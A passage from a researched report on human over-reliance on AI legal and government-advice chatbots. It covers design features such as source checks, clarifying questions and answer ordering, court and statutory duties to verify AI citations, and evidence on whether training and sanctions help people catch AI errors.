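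GDS has made source checks a central part of GOV.UK Chat. It has cut the introduction for new users to three messages, which cover what the chatbot is for, the need to double-check answers, and how GDS uses conversation data. It reports that users expect accuracy warnings and "appreciated" features that make it easy to check an answer at its source. In a follow-up survey, 73% found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. The app study had only 45 survey responses, so those percentages would be about 33 and 29 people.

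None of this shows that users caught more errors. To find out, GDS could show people a mixture of right and wrong answers, with and without the source features, and record what they decide. Popularity is a poor substitute for this test, because participants in Kim and colleagues' study preferred answers with explanations but also followed more of the wrong answers when they came with explanations.

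### Answers that contradict themselves

A wrong answer sometimes contradicts itself, which can warn the reader. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, three of the twelve wrong explanations did so. One answered yes to a question about Brazil's share of South America's population, but its figures contradicted that: about 213 million people in Brazil and about 430 million on the continent, or roughly half. Participants followed 69.7% of the self-contradictory wrong answers and 83.3% of the consistent ones. The contradictions arose by chance, and the three questions they affected may have differed from the rest in other ways too.

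About 70% still followed an answer that a little arithmetic would have disproved. Kim and colleagues suggest detecting contradictions automatically and highlighting them. A legal tool could also generate several answers and point out where they disagree, for example on a notice period. This would take more time and computing power, and would miss any mistake that the model makes consistently. None of the right answers in the experiment contradicted themselves, so the experiment couldn't show how many right answers people would reject because of a highlighted contradiction.

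### Clarifying questions

A chatbot can avoid a mistake by asking for a missing fact. Asking "Do you have any income besides your pension?" would have prevented most of the problems with the winter fuel answer.

Zheng and colleagues found a side effect. Half of their participants answered two questions about their preferences before seeing each plan, and the other half saw the plan without being asked. In one task, a person needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether they wanted to install it themselves, then recommend one that they could install but that would take two weeks to arrive.

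| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct plans unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted faulty plans unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reading a plan | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |

People who had answered the assistant's questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they checked less. They were worst at catching errors in the part of the plan they had been asked about, accepting 60% of those faulty plans compared with 43% when the error was elsewhere. Perhaps they assumed the assistant had dealt with anything it had asked about. A tenant who has just told a chatbot when their tenancy began could easily assume the same about the dates in its answer.

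Clarifying questions can still be worthwhile if they prevent enough errors. Suppose a tool is wrong 10% of the time and users accept 39% of its wrong answers, so 39 of every 1,000 answers mislead someone. If clarifying questions raise acceptance of wrong answers to 52%, the error rate must fall below 7.5% for fewer people to be misled. This seems achievable for questions about benefits and tax, where a single fact often decides the answer. However, the acceptance rates come from shopping and travel, and people may be more careful with a tax bill.

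### Putting the condition first

Designers can also change the order of the answer. GOV.UK Chat's answer to the person with the £33,000 pension began with "No" and mentioned the income threshold only later. LITRG advises users to read the whole response because important caveats may come late. It would be safer to write the answer so that they come early:

> This depends on your total taxable income for the year, not just one pension. You can keep the payment if the £33,000 includes your State Pension and you have no other taxable income. Any other pension, wages, rent or taxable savings interest counts on top of the £33,000. If the total is over £35,000, HMRC will usually take the payment back.

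This version corrects an answer that treated one figure as the person's whole income. Someone who reads only the first sentence now learns that the answer depends on something else, and the remaining sentences list what to add up. Unlike a standing disclaimer, it identifies a specific fact they can check in their own records.

Changing the order leaves several other failures in place. The word "usually" allows for the exemption for people on certain benefits, but a chatbot limited to the public page still couldn't tell the reader who is exempt. The reader may also forget a source of income or add it up wrongly. A different order wouldn't have corrected the answer about the sister's house either, because it had no condition to move.

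The new version is longer, and some people with no other income may worry unnecessarily. GDS could test this by giving people invented finances, some above the threshold and some below, and asking whether they would have to pay. GDS is also considering streaming, which shows the start of an answer while the model is still writing the rest, because answers take 10.7 seconds on average and people are more satisfied with faster ones. The test would be worth running before GDS introduces streaming, because a reader who sees "No" may leave before the condition appears.

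### Refusal and referral to a person

Refusing to answer a legal question keeps people from following a chatbot's wrong answers, but it also deprives others of right answers, and they may then ask a different chatbot with fewer safeguards.

A referral is more useful if the person can act on it. "Consult a solicitor" does little for someone who can't afford one. LITRG directs people on low incomes to TaxAid, a charity that may help them for free. A chatbot could similarly give a tenant the name of a housing charity and a reminder of the court date.

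GDS found that some people wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their personal information. GOV.UK Chat can't arrange that yet, but GDS is working on a way to pass people to a department's support staff within the same interface. An adviser with access to the pensioner's tax record might not need to ask about other income. But handovers would take staff time, and the government launched the chatbot partly to reduce the more than 100,000 calls its helplines receive each day. Handing over every difficult question would defeat that purpose, so the chatbot would have to recognise which questions it is likely to get wrong. That may be hard, because the winter fuel question looked easy and the chatbot answered it confidently.

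### Asking for the user's own view first

A tool can prompt people to commit to an answer before it shows its own. This should make them think about the question independently and give them an answer to compare with the AI's.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with criminal cases. Its experiments come closest to law, although they asked ordinary people to judge guilt from witness statements, not to interpret a rule. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain each judged three cases with help from an invented AI system, which was right twice and then wrong. Half gave their own judgement before seeing the AI's assessment, and half afterwards.

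In the case where the AI was wrong, 66.2% of those who had not yet seen its assessment judged correctly, compared with 36.8% of those who had. When the first group then saw the assessment and had to confirm or change their own judgment, only 43.2% gave the right answer. In the other group, 34.2% were right at the same step, and the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the first group's advantage therefore disappeared, even though they had already recorded their own view.

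Only 25 of the 150 participants adopted the AI's wrong verdict at that step, while 58 gave the right answer. The remaining 67 must have chosen "medium", the only other option. The wrong assessment seems to have made many people unsure of something they could have worked out from the statements. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had much the same result. When the AI was wrong, 31.3% of those who judged first and 29.5% of the others got all three cases right after seeing its assessment.

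Judging a case before seeing the AI's assessment may also reduce accuracy when the AI is right. In the first experiment, 35.1% of people who had not yet seen the AI's correct assessments of two cases judged both correctly, compared with 63.2% of those who had. The second experiment, which used clearer evidence and a finer scale, found no significant difference.

Agudo and colleagues describe more encouraging results from an earlier experiment, conducted by Buçinca and colleagues in 2021, in which people looked for the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Those who answered before seeing a wrong AI suggestion did better than those who saw the suggestion first, although they still over-relied on it. Zheng and colleagues note that features which make people deliberate can reduce over-reliance, but that users rate them less favourably. A company that chose features by customer satisfaction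 might well remove one that reduced over-reliance.

Agudo and colleagues recommend that a person decide first, that the AI then give a second opinion, and that someone else examine any disagreement. A tenant who has no idea how long a notice period should be would gain little from guessing first. A lawyer often has a tentative view, and could write it down with the supporting authority before asking the tool. A solo practitioner may have nobody else to examine a disagreement, but can read the cases on both sides.

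## What training and duties to check can achieve

Courts increasingly require people who use AI to check its output, and employers train staff to do so. How much these measures achieve depends on what checking involves, how long it takes and whether the person can do it.

### Five checks on one answer

Suppose a chatbot tells a tenant in Leeds that section 213 of the Housing Act 2004 gave her landlord 30 days to protect her deposit. A full check of that answer has five steps:

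| Check | What the tenant can do | What software can do | Where legal skill matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source exists | Look up section 213 on the official legislation site | Search a database for the citation | Rarely |
| It says what the answer claims | Find the 30-day limit in the text | Compare quotations and flag doubtful summaries | Finding the binding part of a judgment |
| It is in force | Look for amendment notes | Flag repealed or overruled sources | Partial changes and rules for older tenancies |
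| It applies in this jurisdiction | Confirm that the section covers England | Filter by country or court | Knowing which courts' decisions bind |
| It fits the facts | Compare dates and the type of tenancy | Ask for missing facts | Exceptions and disputed evidence |

The tenant could do much of this herself because her answer rests on one short section of a statute. She would have much more trouble with an answer that rested on three judgments.

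People may be tempted to skip the third check when an answer is worded confidently. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested leading models on Indian law and found high-confidence error rates of up to 31.7%. The models did well on established contract principles but badly on changes such as the 2018 amendments to a statute on contract remedies.

Software can do some of the citation checking. In a test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 with access to case-law searches caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of statements that misdescribed a case. It caught only 52.8% of wrong page references, partly because free databases often lack page numbers. Of 132 genuine citations missing from CourtListener, a free database of American judgments, it wrongly flagged 25.0% as fake, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9%.

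In a test where researchers had planted most of the errors, Anthropic's Claude Code, running the Opus 4.8 model, was right about 76.1% of the passages it flagged but found only 62.8% of the errors. A lawyer could sensibly use such a tool to decide which cases to read first. It wouldn't justify leaving the unflagged cases unread, especially since real errors may be harder to find than planted ones.

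Limited access to the law is a separate obstacle to checking. The free US database CourtListener doesn't show whether a case is still good law, and commercial databases that do can cost up to $100 a query. Canada has a free national database, CanLII, so a tribunal there could reasonably tell a litigant that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search".

None of the five checks will find something the answer left out. *From Process to Evidence* points out that a reviewer can check a false citation against the record, but can find a missing authority only by redoing the research. If the chatbot doesn't tell the tenant that the landlord can protect the deposit late and then go ahead with the eviction, its answer will still pass every check in the table.

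### When checking uses up the time saved

If an answer saves $S$ minutes before any checking and cites $n$ authorities, the saving disappears once each authority takes $S / n$ minutes to check. With invented numbers for a lawyer's research memo and a tenant's question, the results look like this:

| | Lawyer's memo | Tenant's question |
|---|---|---|
| Time without AI | 200 minutes | 40 minutes |
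| Time with AI, before checking | 40 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Authorities cited | 8 | 3 |
| Time to check each one | 10 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Total time checking | 80 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Net saving | 80 minutes | None (15 minutes lost) |
| Saving disappears at | 20 minutes each | 10 minutes each |

Yuvaraj's *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) argues that even lawyers will often gain almost nothing from AI. AI cannot determine whether its output is true, its workings are hard to inspect, and lawyers must not mislead a court, so any gain in efficiency brings a matching need for manual checking. In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), Yuvaraj calls this a hypothesis and applies it to research, drafting and document review. LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* explains that, on this view, automated checking doesn't solve the problem because the checking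 tool may have the same flaws. A practitioner's reply in Slaw, *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), objects that the argument offers no new empirical evidence and that lawyers adopt AI for the parts of a case where it helps.

The argument is weaker than it first appears because it counts reading the cases as extra work. A lawyer who researched the memo by hand would also have read all eight, and those 80 minutes are already part of the 200. A lawyer who checks the tool's answer saves no time on reading the cases, but still saves time on finding them and writing the first draft.

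The cases a tool may have missed are a better argument for Yuvaraj's side. If the lawyer also spends 60 minutes searching for them, the net saving falls from 80 minutes to 20. So the paradox depends largely on whether a careful lawyer has to repeat the search as well as read the results.

The productivity trials are evidence against the claim that the gains are usually negligible. Students using Vincent AI saved time and produced no more hallucinations than students without it. In the Minnesota trial, where students were told to check the sources, AI improved overall performance by nearly 60%, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. But these were student exercises, and nobody seems to have timed lawyers working on court filings who did all five checks and then searched for what was missing.

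### What lawyers and litigants must check

The American Bar Association (ABA), whose model rules most states follow in some form, addressed generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (2024). Under the opinion, lawyers must understand a tool's "capabilities and limitations", and how much they must check its output depends on the tool and the task. They may check less if earlier testing gives them a "reasonable basis for relying on its results".

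This flexibility is sensible, since a list of synonyms needs less checking than a brief, but few lawyers can do the testing. A lawyer who tries 30 questions and finds no errors can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 10%. *From Process to Evidence* adds that results on one task may not carry over to another. A lawyer who has tested a tool on summaries of short documents knows little about how well it builds an argument from long ones, and the vendor may have changed the model since the test.

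The High Court of England and Wales took a firmer line in *Ayinde v Haringey* in June 2025. In one of the two cases it considered, about housing for a homeless man, a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. In the other, a solicitor had relied on the client's AI research, and 18 of the 45 cases cited were fake. The court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, even when somebody else did the research. Courts can respond to a breach with public criticism, a costs order or a referral to the regulator, and in the worst cases with contempt proceedings or a referral to the police.

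The judges also wanted heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures, because guidance alone had not been enough. Written policies can fail too. In the American case *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a law firm's policy required independent verification of AI output, but one of its lawyers filed hallucinated material anyway. The court ordered the lawyer to take training courses on AI.

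California's Senate Bill 574, in force from 1 January 2027, writes some of these principles into law. Carolino reports that lawyers may use AI but may not delegate the practice of law to it or enter confidential information into it. They must take reasonable steps to verify its output and correct errors, and may not file a paper with a citation they have not personally verified. The law firm Holland & Knight reads the citation duty as covering every citation, including one from a paralegal or an old brief. This is demanding but fair, because a false citation does the same damage whatever its source.

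Some courts have put similar duties on everyone who files. Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules in late May 2026 so that filers must verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library. New York adopted a model rule that judges have been able to apply since 1 June 2026. It requires filers to "carefully review" AI-assisted papers and make sure they contain no fabricated cases or statutes. Filers, including people without lawyers, must certify this review by signing.

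These filing rules mostly cover the first two of the five checks, which a court can easily enforce by looking up the case. Holland & Knight thinks reasonable verification in California may extend to the third, whether the authority is still good law. Judging whether a case fits the client's facts remains a matter of ordinary professional competence. Most self-represented litigants have no training in this, so they could comply fully with the Florida rule and still file a brief that cites real cases accurately but relies on irrelevant ones.

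### The EU's duty to support AI literacy

Article 4 of the EU AI Act covers organisations of every kind that supply or use AI, including law firms, advice agencies and chatbot companies. It originally required them to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff (quoted in Mishcon de Reya, *Article 4 AI literacy*). An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026) weakened this duty. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but are expressly not required to guarantee any particular level in any individual.

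The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and was a particular burden on smaller companies. The European Commission and national governments must now support companies' efforts, for instance by publishing practical examples.

An advice agency in Germany can meet the AI literacy requirement without sending anyone on a certified course or appointing an AI officer, according to *AI literacy*, a guide from the regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The regulator recommends that organisations keep records of what they have done, and warns that poor AI literacy could count as a breach of a duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm.

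The change probably matters less than the wording suggests, because the old version never defined a "sufficient" level or required anyone to test whether trained staff caught more errors. Neither version covers the public, so a chatbot company must support the AI literacy of its employees and contractors, but not that of a tenant who asks the chatbot a question.

### Does training help people catch errors?

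No published trial seems to have tested whether training makes people less likely to accept wrong legal answers. In the closest study, *Training for Technology*, Chen and Bao (2026) gave 164 law students an exam in which they had to spot legal issues. Some students had no AI, some could choose to use a model, and others had the same choice plus about ten minutes of training. The training raised the share who used the model from 26% to 41%. It also raised grades by 0.27 points (about a third of a letter grade) compared with access alone. Access without training did not improve performance.

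That improvement took only ten minutes of training, but a better grade doesn't show that students followed fewer of the model's mistakes. Training that encourages people to use AI also exposes them to more wrong answers. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time and its users follow 80% of the wrong answers. Out of 1,000 people with a question, about 21 would follow a wrong answer if 26% used the model, and about 33 would if 41% did. Training would have to cut the over-reliance rate from 80% to about 51% to keep the number at 21.

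In an experiment outside law, Boston University researchers told students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then gave them both kinds of task. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports that the warning made students significantly more likely to check the summaries, but not the mathematics. Some already trusted AI with mathematics, and some said they had too little time. A lawyer whose training covers both fake and misdescribed cases may similarly check only for the fakes.

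AI errors can still mislead people after longer training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to the healthcare newsletter AI-Rx, 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. Half then received ChatGPT suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six cases, and the wrong suggestions still influenced their diagnoses. The newsletter concludes that training doesn't prevent automation bias. The trial does show that training didn't eliminate the bias, but it can't show whether training reduced it, because it had no untrained group for comparison.

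Knowledge of the subject seems to help people catch AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. If law is similar, teaching people to read cases and statutes may protect them at least as much as teaching them about AI. The protection has limits, since even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of those mammograms wrong.

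Encountering a fake citation may also make people more careful. In the survey of 380 Indian law students reported in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, those who had encountered one said they checked more often. The experience may have taught them to check, but students who check more will also find more fakes. A course could test whether the experience makes students check more by planting false citations in exercises for them to discover.

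These studies provide little evidence about how long any effect lasts. A useful trial would randomly assign lawyers or benefits advisers to training or no training, then give them a mixture of right and wrong AI answers. It would record how many of each they accepted and test them again six months later, when they were back to working under their usual deadlines.

### Why sanctions haven't ended the problem

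Training can correct ignorance about AI. Many of the first lawyers to face sanctions said they did not know AI could invent cases, or thought it worked like Westlaw, according to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026). That excuse is much less believable now that other courts have cited *Mata v. Avianca* 289 times, by Lexis's count as of June 2026.

Some lawyers keep citing fake cases even after a personal warning. In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had promised not to do so again. Scientific American reports that a justice noted the lawyer then cited "nonexistent cases at the end of the very next sentence". Other lawyers tell judges that they had no time to check, and more publicity won't solve that problem.

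A rough calculation shows why fines may have a limited effect. If a lawyer's time is worth $200 an hour and the full check of the eight authorities takes 80 minutes, the check costs about $267. If one unchecked filing in 2,000 leads to a penalty, the penalty would have to exceed about $533,000 for the check to save money on average. That is nearly five times the *Couvrette* penalty, the largest against a lawyer in the American entries. Confirming only that the eight cases exist might take eight minutes and cost about $27, so a penalty of about $53,000 would be enough. Lawyers also care about their reputation, their licence and their clients, so few will decide on cost alone. Still, sanctions probably do more to make lawyers confirm that a case exists than to make them read it.

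*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues, more optimistically, that lawyers now check AI-written briefs because the penalty for not checking outweighs the effort of checking. It cites sanctions, and court orders that require lawyers to certify their use of AI. This evidence shows what courts demand, but not how many lawyers comply. Liu and colleagues take the opposite view, citing judges who say that lighter sanctions have failed to deter lawyers, and the growing number of cases.

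The number of reported cases can't show how well training and duties to check work, because nobody knows how many filings use AI. Shah and Levy estimate that 18% of new federal complaints contain AI writing, but their estimate leaves out briefs and motions, where most case citations appear. Most lawyers may be checking carefully while a small minority accounts for all the reported cases. If the count levels off, sanctions may be working, models may be improving, or judges may have stopped writing about every fake citation.

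Researchers could test the effect of Florida's rule by taking random samples of filings from before and after May 2026 and checking every citation. They could then compare the change in errors with the change in a state without such a rule. This would also reveal errors that no judge or opponent noticed.

### People with one question

Professionals can be reached before they make a mistake, through employers, regulators and compulsory courses. A tenant who has just received an eviction notice has no equivalent. She may ask a chatbot about the law only once in her life, and even if she had taken a course two years earlier, it would probably be of little use.

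*Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) examines 153 Reddit posts by people who had used AI for their own legal problems. Only about 17% described checking the advice independently, most commonly by comparing several models (15 posts). Comparison can expose an error when the models disagree, but they may have learned the same outdated rule from the same web pages. In 30 threads, posters invited criticism of the AI's advice while they could still change their plans. Replies may help, but a tenant, for example, can't easily tell whether one comes from a housing lawyer or a landlord.

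Many of the others may have checked without mentioning it, so the figures don't show that 83% of people check nothing. People who write about AI on Reddit are also unusual, and may know more about its faults than most people do.

Liu and colleagues want the material that courts already give people without lawyers to explain the risks of AI and how to check citations. This is worth doing because the material reaches people when they have a case. But knowing how to spot a fake citation is probably less urgent for the tenant than knowing the deadline for her response, where to send it and who can look at her papers before then. A court could print all three on the first page of the claim form, so that she could quickly check the chatbot's answer against them.
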